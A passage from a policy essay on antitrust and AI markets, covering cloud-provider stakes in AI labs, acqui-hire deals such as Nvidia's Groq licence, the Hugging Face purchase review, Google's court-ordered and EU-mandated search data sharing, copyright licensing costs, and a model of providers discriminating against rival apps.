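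A similar order might work less well for AI. A patent is a public document that explains the invention, so permission to use it is often enough. AI developers keep many of their methods and parameters secret, and a court would have to order them to disclose these for a licence to be worth much. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly with a nearly guaranteed return. A laboratory that must recover its research costs in a competitive market might cut its research if it expected to give the results away.

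### Cloud companies' stakes in AI laboratories

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. It published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report that does not determine whether anyone broke the law.

Each cloud company had invested in a laboratory that promised to spend much of the money on that company's cloud services. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the laboratory spends all of it on computing that costs the company $2.5 billion to provide. The company gets its shares for a net cost of $2.5 billion, as long as it has no other customer for the same machines. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner failed, it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

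The investors also gained some say in how the laboratories operated. At least one agreement gave a cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and another effectively prevented a laboratory from releasing a model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. Some partners exchanged engineers. One cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. In return, the laboratories received large discounts, technical help and access to their partners' business customers.

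FTC staff identified three risks: cloud companies might limit other developers' access to chips or skilled staff, laboratories might find it hard to change provider, and cloud companies might use confidential information to compete with their partners. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. That is good evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show that the company was deliberately favouring its partner. To establish favouritism, the FTC would have had to question other laboratories and cloud companies, which it did not do for this study.

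Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chairman, dissented from part of the report, according to Troutman (2025). The FTC has not sued over any of the three partnerships.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same partnerships under merger law. British law recognises three levels of control over a company, from lowest to highest: material influence over its policy, de facto control and legal control. The CMA can review a deal only if it gives the buyer one of these levels or moves the buyer to a higher one, as Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* explains. The target must also have enough British revenue, or the two companies must together have a large enough share of a British market.

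| Partnership | Reported investment by January 2025 | Laboratory's reported cloud commitment | Result in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | No change in the level of control (March 2025) |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | Revenue and market share too small (September 2024) |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | No material influence (November 2024) |

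The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and had not gained de facto control, even after investing billions more. It therefore had no new merger to review. The CMA took about 14 months to reach that conclusion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025).

The CMA also said its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. In all three cases, the CMA stopped before assessing whether the partnership harmed competition.

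Microsoft loosened its hold on OpenAI while regulators were investigating. In July 2024 it gave up its observer seat on the board, in response to regulators, according to press reports at the time. In October 2025 it gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new cloud contracts, probably more because OpenAI needed computing power that Microsoft couldn't supply than because of regulators. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27%.

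### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

A large company can also get most of what it wants from a start-up by licensing its technology and hiring its key staff, without buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft paid the chatbot developer Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence, and hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.AI and Windsurf. Google paid $2.4 billion for the Windsurf licence and hired the start-up's chief executive and several researchers, according to The National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*.

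Nvidia made the largest such deal in December 2025 with Groq, which designs inference chips. Most reports put the price at $20 billion, though Reuters put it at about $17 billion. Nvidia received a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, so Groq can still use it and license it to others. Groq's chief executive and most of its software engineers and hardware designers moved to Nvidia, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*.

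Nvidia and Groq did not notify the deal under the HSR Act, which covers purchases of shares and assets. The FTC office that administers the act has long held that a non-exclusive licence isn't an asset, whatever its price, and hiring people doesn't count either. Mondaq's *When Is A Transaction That Avoids HSR A Transaction For Avoidance?* describes the main exception, Rule 801.90, under which officials disregard any arrangement that companies adopt to avoid the act and look at the substance of the deal. The article argues that the rule should apply only to deals that involve subterfuge and have no economic substance. Groq still runs its cloud service and announced a new $350 million funding round in August 2026, so Nvidia can argue that this was a genuine licensing and hiring deal.

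The price makes that argument harder to accept. Investors had valued Groq at about $7 billion, so Nvidia paid nearly three times that for a licence that Groq could also sell to Nvidia's competitors. Presumably much of the $20 billion was for the engineers, and for removing a rival team from the market. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued in March 2026 that Groq's technology would be worth less to other licensees once the people who were improving it had left.

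The Justice Department opened an investigation soon after the deal. If it finds a violation, it may fine Nvidia but would probably not require the company to undo the deal, according to people who spoke to The Indian Express. A fine under the HSR Act punishes a company for failing to notify regulators, whether or not the deal harmed competition. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 a day, or about $19 million for a full year, which is roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia paid.

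Undoing the deal would require a different case under the Clayton Act, with proof that the deal may substantially reduce competition. The agencies can bring such a case even if nobody had to report the deal to them, according to Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry*. But a court can't order engineers to return to their old employer. It could cancel the licence, though by March 2026 Nvidia was already building Groq's technology into a new computing platform.

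David Wong, in a *Yale Law Journal* comment summarised by The National Law Review, argues that skilled people and their knowledge are assets under the Clayton Act. If courts agreed, the agencies would have a clearer basis for challenging deals in which a buyer hires a start-up's staff and also makes a large payment to the start-up. A rule limited to such deals would leave most job changes alone, because a new employer ordinarily pays nothing to the old one. A broader rule against hiring could restrict workers' freedom to change jobs and hold down their pay.

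These deals can also help competition. They can give a struggling start-up money and customers, and people may be more willing to start or fund companies if they know a large firm might pay for the team. But FTC commissioner Mark Meador worries about companies hiring talented people mainly to keep them away from competitors. Ferguson has said that no single rule could cover every deal, though the FTC may issue guidance. Courts have had few chances to rule on such deals, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026).

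British and European authorities have been more willing to treat a team of employees as a business. In September 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger because Microsoft had taken over both its staff and its technology. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but could not review it after a court limited the Commission's power to take on deals below the usual revenue thresholds.

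### Nvidia's sales practices

The Justice Department's wider investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ*, by 2024 officials were looking into complaints that Nvidia delayed orders for customers who also used other companies' chips, made cloud companies buy its networking equipment along with its processors, and charged customers more for that equipment if they chose rival processors. Nvidia denied the allegations.

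In the autumn of 2026, NDTV carried a Reuters report that officials were also asking whether Nvidia had offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. During a shortage, a larger allocation can be worth more than a discount. Suppose a cloud company wants 10,000 chips, and Nvidia offers 8,000 on their own or all 10,000 if the company also buys Nvidia's networking equipment. If each chip earns the company $20,000 more than it costs, the extra 2,000 chips are worth $40 million. A rival maker of networking equipment would have to undercut Nvidia by $40 million to win the order, even if its product were just as good.

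Nvidia has acknowledged giving priority to customers who are likely to put its chips to use quickly, which is a reasonable way to allocate a scarce product. It can also argue that processors and networking equipment work better when one company designs them together. To win a tying case, the government would have to show that Nvidia made the sale of its chips conditional on buying its networking equipment. Nvidia's customers would be the best witnesses, but they may not want to testify against a supplier they can't replace.

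Authorities in Britain, the European Union, France, South Korea and China have also looked into Nvidia, but Kirkwood (2025) found in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* that these efforts had largely stalled, even though French officials raided the company's offices in September 2023. Kirkwood suggests that governments hoping to build their own AI data centres may be reluctant to confront the company that supplies their chips.

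In November 2026, hours after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, the news site Semafor reported that the company faced an American antitrust investigation. According to NDTV Profit, Semafor did not explain what the investigation covered, so it may have been the investigation already under way.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Officials can act on Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face before Nvidia takes control of the company. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers publish and download open-weight models. Nvidia announced the $12.93 billion purchase in September 2026 and expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. The price includes up to about $1 billion in shares to retain employees, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Unlike the Groq deal, this is an ordinary acquisition, and its price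 is far above the notification threshold.

Justice Department officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face and have shared at least 3 million models on it, according to Nvidia figures in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. Nvidia could disadvantage AMD or Google without removing anything from the site, by making sure that models ran well on its own chips from the first day while versions for other chips arrived later or were harder to find.

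Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to every company's chips and cloud services. A promise in a press release is hard to enforce, but the Justice Department could ask the company to put it into a consent decree. Someone would then have to monitor thousands of small technical decisions about defaults, search results and software updates.

Nvidia's best defence may be that its power over Hugging Face would be limited. Model files are easy to copy, so developers who distrusted the new owner could publish the same models elsewhere, but the tools, links and habits that have built up around the site would be harder to move. Officials have asked about Hugging Face's competitors, presumably to find out how easily users could leave.

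### The FTC's Microsoft inquiry

The FTC opened an investigation of Microsoft in November 2024. It is examining whether Microsoft's licence terms make Windows and Office harder or more expensive to use on competing clouds. About a third of the questions in an early demand were about AI, including whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had led it to drop its own competing projects, according to News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices*.

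In early 2026 the FTC demanded information from at least six of Microsoft's competitors about how Microsoft bundles AI, security and identity software with its other products (Sophia, *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices, questions rivals*). An office that already pays for Microsoft's AI assistant as part of a package has little reason to buy another company's, even if that one is somewhat better. But a package can be cheaper and easier to manage, so the FTC would have to separate those benefits from any harm to competitors.

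According to *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook* (Kim, 2026), it became clear in June that the FTC was looking at whether AI features in Microsoft 365 help to lock in customers. Two years after the investigation began, the FTC had not announced a lawsuit. In October the CMA raised its own concern that Microsoft makes it too difficult for business customers to switch, Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*.

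### Years of delay

An antitrust case over frontier AI could easily take so long that the court ends up ruling on a market that no longer exists. The first AT&T suit took seven years, and the government's case over Google's search monopoly took almost five years from filing to the first order on remedies. The record for computing capacity at a single site has recently doubled every seven months, and at that rate it would grow about 380-fold in five years.

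Delay matters less where companies keep their positions for a long time. AI developers overtake each other too often for a case over who has the best model to be worthwhile. Nvidia has led the market for AI chips for about a decade, and the same three companies have led cloud computing for almost as long, so a five-year case against one of them could still be useful.

An investigation can also change a company's behaviour long before a judge rules. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case thirteen years later. But in the year it was sued, IBM began to sell software separately from its computers, which helped independent software companies grow. Historians disagree about how much the lawsuit influenced that decision. Microsoft's departure from OpenAI's board is a smaller example of the same effect.

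Merger review is faster because officials can act before the companies combine. The Justice Department announced a quicker review option in 2026. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* took it as a sign of a friendlier attitude to business, so faster reviews may mean more approvals.

### Remedies that leave the capital where it is

Most antitrust remedies don't change who owns the infrastructure. A company that pays a fine or drops a contract term still owns its data centres, and AT&T kept its factories and telephone lines when it settled its antitrust case in 1956.

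Even a break-up may leave the same people as owners. A second lawsuit against AT&T, filed in 1974, led to the separation of its local telephone business in 1984. Shareholders kept their AT&T shares and, for every ten, received one share in each of seven new regional companies, so their ownership of the network was at first unchanged. If a court separated Google's cloud business in this way, Google's shareholders would own both companies, which Belloc and Chesterton would not have counted as distributing ownership.

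Supporters of break-ups reply that the aim is to change companies' incentives, not to increase the number of shareholders. After 1984 the regional companies chose their own equipment suppliers, and Western Electric had to compete for their orders, which the 1949 suit had tried and failed to achieve. A separate Google cloud company would likewise have less reason to favour Google's models when allocating scarce chips. This would give other developers better access and put new managers in charge of the data centres, even if the same people still owned them.

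### Political influence

Antitrust officials work for elected governments, which may want to protect a large company for reasons unrelated to competition. In the 1950s Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, told the attorney general that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The government settled the case, and a congressional committee later condemned the settlement as ineffective.

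Nvidia has similar advantages today because American officials regard its chips as important in competing with China. President Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia shares, and Huang accompanied him on a diplomatic trip to China. One of Groq's investors is 1789 Capital, where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. When Reuters asked about the Hugging Face review, a Justice Department spokesperson declined to discuss it but said the department would continue to prioritise the advancement of "Super Intelligence".

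The record so far doesn't show that politics has protected Nvidia. The investigation has continued under presidents of both parties, officials have widened it since 2024, and Reuters found no indication that Trump was involved. American law also lets state governments and private companies bring their own antitrust cases even if the Justice Department doesn't, but they rarely have the money or confidential documents that a case against Nvidia would need.

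### Which kind of control has moved

None of these AI cases has transferred ownership of a laboratory, a chip design or a data centre. The Arm case affected ownership only by stopping Nvidia from buying Arm.

No antitrust order has given an AI developer better access to compute either. The 1956 decree shows that such an order can help new companies if they can also reach customers. An order that opened one of Nvidia's technologies to other chipmakers would achieve little if customers still had to buy Nvidia chips to get a full allocation.

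Regulatory pressure has had a small effect on the direction of AI development. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI, it lost the right to attend board meetings, but the seat had never carried a vote. Nvidia gained much more control through the Groq deal than Microsoft gave up. Engineers who had been designing a rival to Nvidia's chips now work on Nvidia's own products, and even a successful case under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act would leave them there.

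Enforcement could still make the most difference in the Hugging Face case. If the government blocks Nvidia's purchase, the site will stay independent of the largest chip designer. If it accepts conditions instead, Nvidia will own the site, and rivals' access will depend on how precisely the decree defines equal treatment and who monitors compliance.

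## Orders and rules that make dominant firms share data

In 1956 a court order opened AT&T's patents to other companies. An American court and the European Commission are now trying to do something similar with Google's records of what people search for and click on. Both measures allow AI chatbot companies to receive the data, which makes these the closest existing examples of a legal duty to share an input to AI. As of early December 2026, no rival appears to have received data under either measure.

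### The American case against Google

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with the results. Google had paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others to make it their default search engine. Such payments totaled more than $26 billion in 2021, and the contracts covered about half of all American searches.

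The contracts mattered because search engines learn from their users. If most people who look up an obscure error message click on the fourth result, the engine can move that result to the top. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, found that people enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on phones. The gap is even wider for unusual searches. Of 3.7 million different phrases typed into Google or Microsoft's Bing in one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

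The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, which accounts for a fifth of American searches, and to stop paying for default placement. Mehta refused to order the sale because Google owed its position partly to lawful work and because Chrome depends heavily on Google's other systems. He rejected the payment ban because losing the money might hurt phone makers and small browser developers, and because Google would save billions if they kept it as the default anyway. Google can keep paying, but its contracts can last no more than a year and cannot stop partners from offering rival products. Mehta also ordered Google to share data, to reduce the advantage it had gained from the old contracts.

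### What Google has to share

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to give qualifying rivals data about its index, the database of web pages from which it draws its results. For each page, a rival gets an identifying number, the web address, a note of any duplicates, the dates when Google first saw and last visited the page, a spam score and a device-type label. Each rival gets this data only once, around the time it qualifies.

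Google's list does not include the contents of the pages, so a rival still has to visit the addresses and build its own index. Witnesses told the court that an index good enough for 80% of queries is expensive but achievable. The other 20% is much harder because the answers are on obscure pages. With the list, a rival would know where to look for them.

Google must also share the user data behind two of its ranking systems, Glue and RankEmbed. Glue is a vast log of queries and what people did with the results. RankEmbed is an AI model that is especially good with unusual queries, and Google trains it partly on search logs. Rivals will get this data at least twice. Google does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or finished models. It may charge only the marginal cost of supplying the index and user data.

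A rival can also buy finished results from Google, an arrangement called syndication, while it improves its own search engine. Each licence lasts five years, and its financial terms are no worse than those Google gives its other customers. In the first year, a rival may use Google's results for at most 40% of its American queries. The limit then falls each year at a pace the court will set.

A search engine with 100 million American queries a year could therefore send 40 million to Google and would have to answer the other 60 million itself. It can choose which ones to send, so if a fifth of its queries are too obscure for its own index, Google's results could cover all of them until the limit falls below 20%. Only queries from human users count, which may exclude searches that an AI agent starts on its own.

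To receive any of this, a company must be a "qualified competitor". It must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, present a plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to American national security. Google persuaded the court to make companies requalify every year, in case one took the data and then gave up on competing.

A technical committee of five experts monitors compliance with the order. Google pays the committee's costs and chooses one of the five members. The committee can interview Google's staff and inspect its source code. The order took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years.

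### Why chatbot companies can qualify

At the first trial, in 2023, no witness described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing on remedies testified almost entirely about generative AI. By then, chatbots routinely searched the web before answering, which developers call grounding. Without it, a model has no information about events after its training data ends.

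The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that Judge Mehta included AI companies to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to generative AI. The order covers products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of subjects, such as ChatGPT, but not programs that only edit photographs.

Google wants the appeals court to remove AI companies from the order. In its brief, Google argues that their products "did not even exist" in the period the government sued over, and that the companies are succeeding without Google's help, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*. The first argument is weak, since a remedy has to work in today's market. The second is stronger because Mehta himself found that generative AI was highly competitive and had plenty of capital, and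 OpenAI now has around a billion users.

But without AI companies, perhaps few firms would use the order. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that hardly any firm is now likely to build a conventional rival to Google, even with access to its data.

### A year without any data

In January 2026 Google asked Mehta to pause the data-sharing order during its appeal, arguing that it could never recover trade secrets once rivals had seen them, according to Storyboard18's *Google seeks delay on sharing search data as it appeals antitrust ruling* (2026). In May Mehta refused for the time being, because any sharing was still months away. The government must give 45 days' notice before sharing starts, and Google can then ask again, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*.

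The order therefore remains in force, but putting it into practice has been slow. In May the technical committee still had two empty seats, and nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the detailed tests for qualifying. The government hoped that sharing could begin in the autumn or winter, an estimate Mehta called "rosy".

Google and the government have also argued over how to run the scheme. In June Mehta limited Google's access to what its rivals tell the committee, according to Koenig's *Judge Limits Google's Access To Search Rival's Data* (2026). In the autumn Google complained that the government's proposed measures went beyond his order, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports.

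User data will probably take the longest to share. Once the government has decided on privacy safeguards, Google has up to six months to build them. Even if the government had made that decision on 5 December 2026, a year after the judgment, rivals might have had to wait until June 2027 for the data.

Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December (Koenig, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, 2026), but the court scheduled the argument for January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026). The appeal could make the order tougher, since the states are asking the court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine, which Mehta refused to do (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026).

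### What click data is worth

The best evidence on what rivals would gain from shared data comes from *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025). They ran a field experiment with American desktop users and used the results to model how people choose between Google and Bing, which together have 93% of that market.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* reports an experiment in which some Google users had to choose a search engine. This raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points, so the trouble of changing a setting does not explain why most people stay on Google. Other users accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks. Their opinion of Bing improved, and 33% preferred to keep using it.

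The researchers also changed some people's default search engine from Google to Bing. They told these people to use Bing temporarily, but 40% stayed with it permanently, according to the researchers' summary on ProMarket, a website about competition policy. Of those who stayed, 44% said they had forgotten to switch back, which is about 18% of everyone who tried Bing.

In the model, correcting people's beliefs about quality and removing the obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points, roughly doubling it. Each consumer would gain the equivalent of $6 per year.

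Allcott and colleagues used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how much Bing's results improve as it collects more data. They concluded that giving Microsoft all of Google's click and query data might have only a limited effect on market shares. One likely reason is diminishing returns. If Bing already has data from 10,000 people searching for the same thing, data from another 90,000 will barely improve its results. More data helps most with rare queries, but a user may not enter enough of those to notice the improvement.

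A smaller search engine could gain more from shared data than Bing because it starts with much less. The experiment also left out phones, where Google's lead is about twice as large, and did not measure what the data would be worth to a chatbot company. Even so, the study raises doubts about Mehta's choice of remedies, because he relied heavily on data sharing, which had a weak effect in the model, and let Google keep paying for defaults, which had a strong effect in the experiment.

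In *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, Sharma (2026) agrees that the new limits on contracts will achieve little, because Google can outbid everyone each year. Soon after the judgment, Apple signed a multi-year deal to use Google's Gemini model in its Siri assistant. Sharma still thinks that fresh data and cheap syndicated results could help companies that offer something different, such as private search or subscriptions. A Google competitor helped fund the research behind the article.

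### Europe's Article 6(11)

Under Article 6(11) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act, the owner of any search engine that the European Commission has designated as a gatekeeper must give other search engines that engine's ranking, query, click and view data. The owner must make personal data anonymous first and offer the data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The EU did not have to win a lawsuit to impose this duty.

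Google has had this duty since March 2024, but at first it had considerable freedom in how to comply. It released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had entered it in the previous 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, estimated that this threshold excluded about 99% of distinct queries.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted binding instructions for Google to share anonymized search data with rivals. Search Engine Journal's *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* reports that chatbots can receive the data if they count as online search engines under the act. A company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of operation or enough investment, and it must pass a security screening and an independent audit. It can use the data for grounding, but not to train general AI models or copy Google's results.

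The EU has ordered Google to start sharing search data in January 2027, according to *EU orders Google to open Android AI features, share search data* (Pala, 2026). *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the full decision gives rivals daily records for five years, with each user's location narrowed to a statistical district.

| | American order | European decision |
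|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Remedy for an illegal monopoly | Standing duty on gatekeepers |
| User data | At least two releases | Daily records |
| Help with an index | One list of addresses and related facts | Addresses of pages that users viewed |
| Finished results | For up to 40% of queries in the first year | None |
| Price of data | Marginal cost | Based on cost |
| AI training | Allowed for improving a search or chatbot product, but not on syndicated results | Not for general AI models |
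| Length | Six years | Five years' access |

The European data should be more useful for recent events, since a search engine can see each day what people search for and click on. The American order gives more help to a company still building an index. A company active in both places could use both, though each scheme restricts how it may use the data.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Search records can reveal a lot about a person even without a name. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million queries from some 650,000 users, replacing each name with a number. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, by combining details from her searches.

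Google said the Commission's draft plan would force it to hand over people's private questions about health, family and money with "dangerously ineffective privacy protections", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google May Have To Share Search Data With Rivals*. The final decision removes search histories, exact times and some rare or very long queries from the shared data. Removing the histories would make it much harder to identify someone the way the reporters identified Arnold. Privacy experts helped design the method, and Google may check a recipient for serious security risks before sharing data, as InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ επιβάλλει στην Google αλλαγές για Android και Search* (2026) reports.

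Some privacy risk will remain, because a single query can contain a name and an illness. Mehta accepted that the American data would probably still contain highly sensitive information after safeguards, which is one reason he barred recipients from selling it or passing it on without permission.

Stronger privacy protection makes the data less useful, because the rare queries most likely to identify someone are also the ones Google's rivals have seen least. Google therefore has a commercial reason to ask for strict privacy rules, whatever it thinks of the risks. The head of the French search engine Qwant accused Google of using "excessive anonymisation thresholds" to delay sharing, according to IT-Online's *Europe requires Google to share data* (2026).

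Google's other main objection is that forced sharing would expose its trade secrets and weaken the incentive to innovate. Its economist Kevin Murphy told the American court that Google would invest less in search if it regularly had to share the benefits with rivals. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, replied that stronger rivals would force Google to keep improving. The US Department of Justice also argued that nobody could reverse-engineer Google's search engine from the index data.

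Mehta narrowed the order in response to the concern about incentives. He limited the index data to one release and left out the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of five billion people, places and things. The remaining data is similar to what Google once shared voluntarily with Yahoo Japan, so it is hard to argue that disclosing it would ruin Google's business.

### Copyright as a rule about access

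Google alone holds its search data, but millions of authors and publishers own the text that AI developers train on. Copyright law therefore helps determine who can build a model, although legislators did not write it for that purpose.

In the United States, developers usually rely on fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the developer copied and the effect on the market for the original. Several rulings in 2025 applied this test to AI:

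- In February Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Ross appealed.
- In June Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use. Anthropic could also buy printed books and scan them, but it had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies.
- Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had not shown enough harm to their market. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

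Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated copies came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Even the usual legal minimum of $750 per work would have cost $375 million, enough to bankrupt most start-ups. Buying books is cheaper, since a million would cost $15 million if each cost $15 to buy and scan. But Judge Alsup's reasoning depended partly on Anthropic keeping its scans to itself, so small developers cannot safely assume that they may share one set.

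Other countries' laws include copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Under a 2019 EU directive, research organisations can copy works they have lawful access to, and publishers cannot opt out. Companies can do the same unless the owner has reserved its rights. Japan allows copying for data analysis, including by companies, unless it would unreasonably harm the owner. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research.

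Research exceptions can help small companies indirectly. LAION, a German non-profit, published a huge list of image links and captions, and AI companies trained on it. In 2024 a Hamburg court held that the research exception covered LAION's copying of a photographer's picture to compile the list.

Where no exception applies, developers may need a licence. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Google reportedly agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. Ten licences at Reddit's price would cost about $600 million a year. That would add about 1.5% to Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which has recently run at nearly $40 billion a year, but it is more than four times the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

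Licences don't have to favour the richest developers so strongly. A publisher loses nothing by also selling to a small developer at a lower price, unless it has promised one buyer exclusive rights. Groups of publishers could charge a share of revenue, as music societies often do with radio stations. At 2%, a start-up with $5 million in revenue would pay $100,000.

A broad exception would cost new developers even less, but authors would lose income and bargaining power. Many authors are the kind of small owners that Belloc and Chesterton wanted the law to protect.

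Google has a further advantage because publishers want to appear in its search results. The government argued in the search case that publishers therefore let Google's software copy their pages while blocking its rivals' software. It asked Judge Mehta to make Google give publishers more choice over how it uses their work, but he refused because the request had nothing to do with the illegal contracts.

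### Why data is easier to share than machines

Google keeps its search records when it gives rivals a copy, and each copy costs little to make, so marginal cost is a workable price for data. Giving another company access to chips, by contrast, may mean buying more chips or displacing a customer. But shared data is harder to take back than access to chips. If Google wins its appeal after rivals have received its records, a court can order them to delete the files but cannot undo what their engineers learned from them.

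Search data would probably do little to help a company train a frontier model. Google has more of it than anyone, yet Mehta found that the company does not use click and query data to pretrain its base Gemini models. Google considered doing so and decided that the benefits did not justify it. This data mainly helps a search engine find the page a person wants. It is a poor substitute for the chips, engineers and practice environments that developers need to improve a model's coding or mathematics.

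DuckDuckGo is one of the companies most likely to receive Google's data. Its Duck.ai service lets people talk to other companies' models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The data could help DuckDuckGo find better web pages for those models to read, but it would still depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for the models.

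## Duties on cloud and model providers to serve rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic supply models to DuckDuckGo's chat service and also run chatbots that compete with it. Many other software companies depend on a competitor in the same way, and some AI laboratories rent Google's machines while competing with its models. A supplier can weaken such a rival without cutting it off, by answering its requests more slowly, limiting how many it accepts, keeping new features for its own products or raising the price.

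### When bad service pays

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that sells access to its AI model and also runs its own app on that model. Independent developers buy access to the model for competing apps. The company first sets the fee and the quality of service each app will get, such as speed and reliability. Developers then decide whether to enter the market, and customers choose an app by price and quality.

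Worse service for the rivals sends some of their customers to the provider's own app. It also drives some rivals out of the market, and they stop paying fees. In the model, the provider serves its own app better than its rivals' apps when

w × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × r × e / q

- w is the share of an app's quality that depends on the provider's service.
- m is the provider's profit margin on its own app.
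- S is the market share of that app, and s is the share of each rival.
- p is the fee that each rival pays.
- r is the probability that a rival enters, and e measures how strongly that probability responds to better service.
- q is the quality of service that rivals receive.

The left side is what the provider's own app gains from the difference in service, and the right side is the fee income at stake. Suppose that w is 0.8, m is 2, S is 0.5, s is 0.1, p is 0.224, and r and e are both 0.5, in the model's arbitrary units. If each extra unit of quality costs more than the last, so that the marginal cost of quality q is q, the provider gives its own app a quality of 0.4 and its rivals 0.2. The left side is then 0.48 and the right side is 0.28, and the difference of 0.2 equals the gap in service quality.

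The gap shrinks as the fee rises, because each rival becomes a more valuable customer. If market shares stay the same, the gap disappears at a fee of about 0.77. Capping the fee without regulating quality would therefore give the provider more reason to serve its rivals badly.

The gap in this example arises mostly because the provider earns more from its own app, not because it sabotages rivals. If it had no app of its own and charged the same fee, it would give developers a quality of about 0.24, only slightly more than 0.2. A rule of strict equality could reduce quality for many people. Under such a rule, with three rivals and unchanged shares and fees, the provider would choose a quality of about 0.23 for every app. The rivals would gain a little, but the half of the market that uses the provider's app would get much worse service.

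Besanson also estimates the gap for real companies, and Google's is the largest, at 0.27. The formula can't produce that figure, because with the paper's own values for Google (a w of 0.8 and a margin of 0.4), the best quality Google would choose for its own apps is 0.08. The paper's other baseline values would give rivals about 0.19, which is better service than Google's own apps would get. Besanson calls the company figures illustrative, and says the same of an estimate that discrimination costs users $35 billion to $95 billion a year. The model helps identify what makes foreclosure profitable, but it provides no evidence that any company is foreclosing rivals.

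### Besanson's neutrality rules

Besanson would regulate a provider only if developers depend heavily on it and would find it hard to leave, it competes with them, and there is evidence of discrimination. The provider would have to give comparable customers the same quality of service it gives its own products, on fair terms. If its assistant chooses between outside tools and the provider's own, the provider would have to keep records of those choices for auditors.

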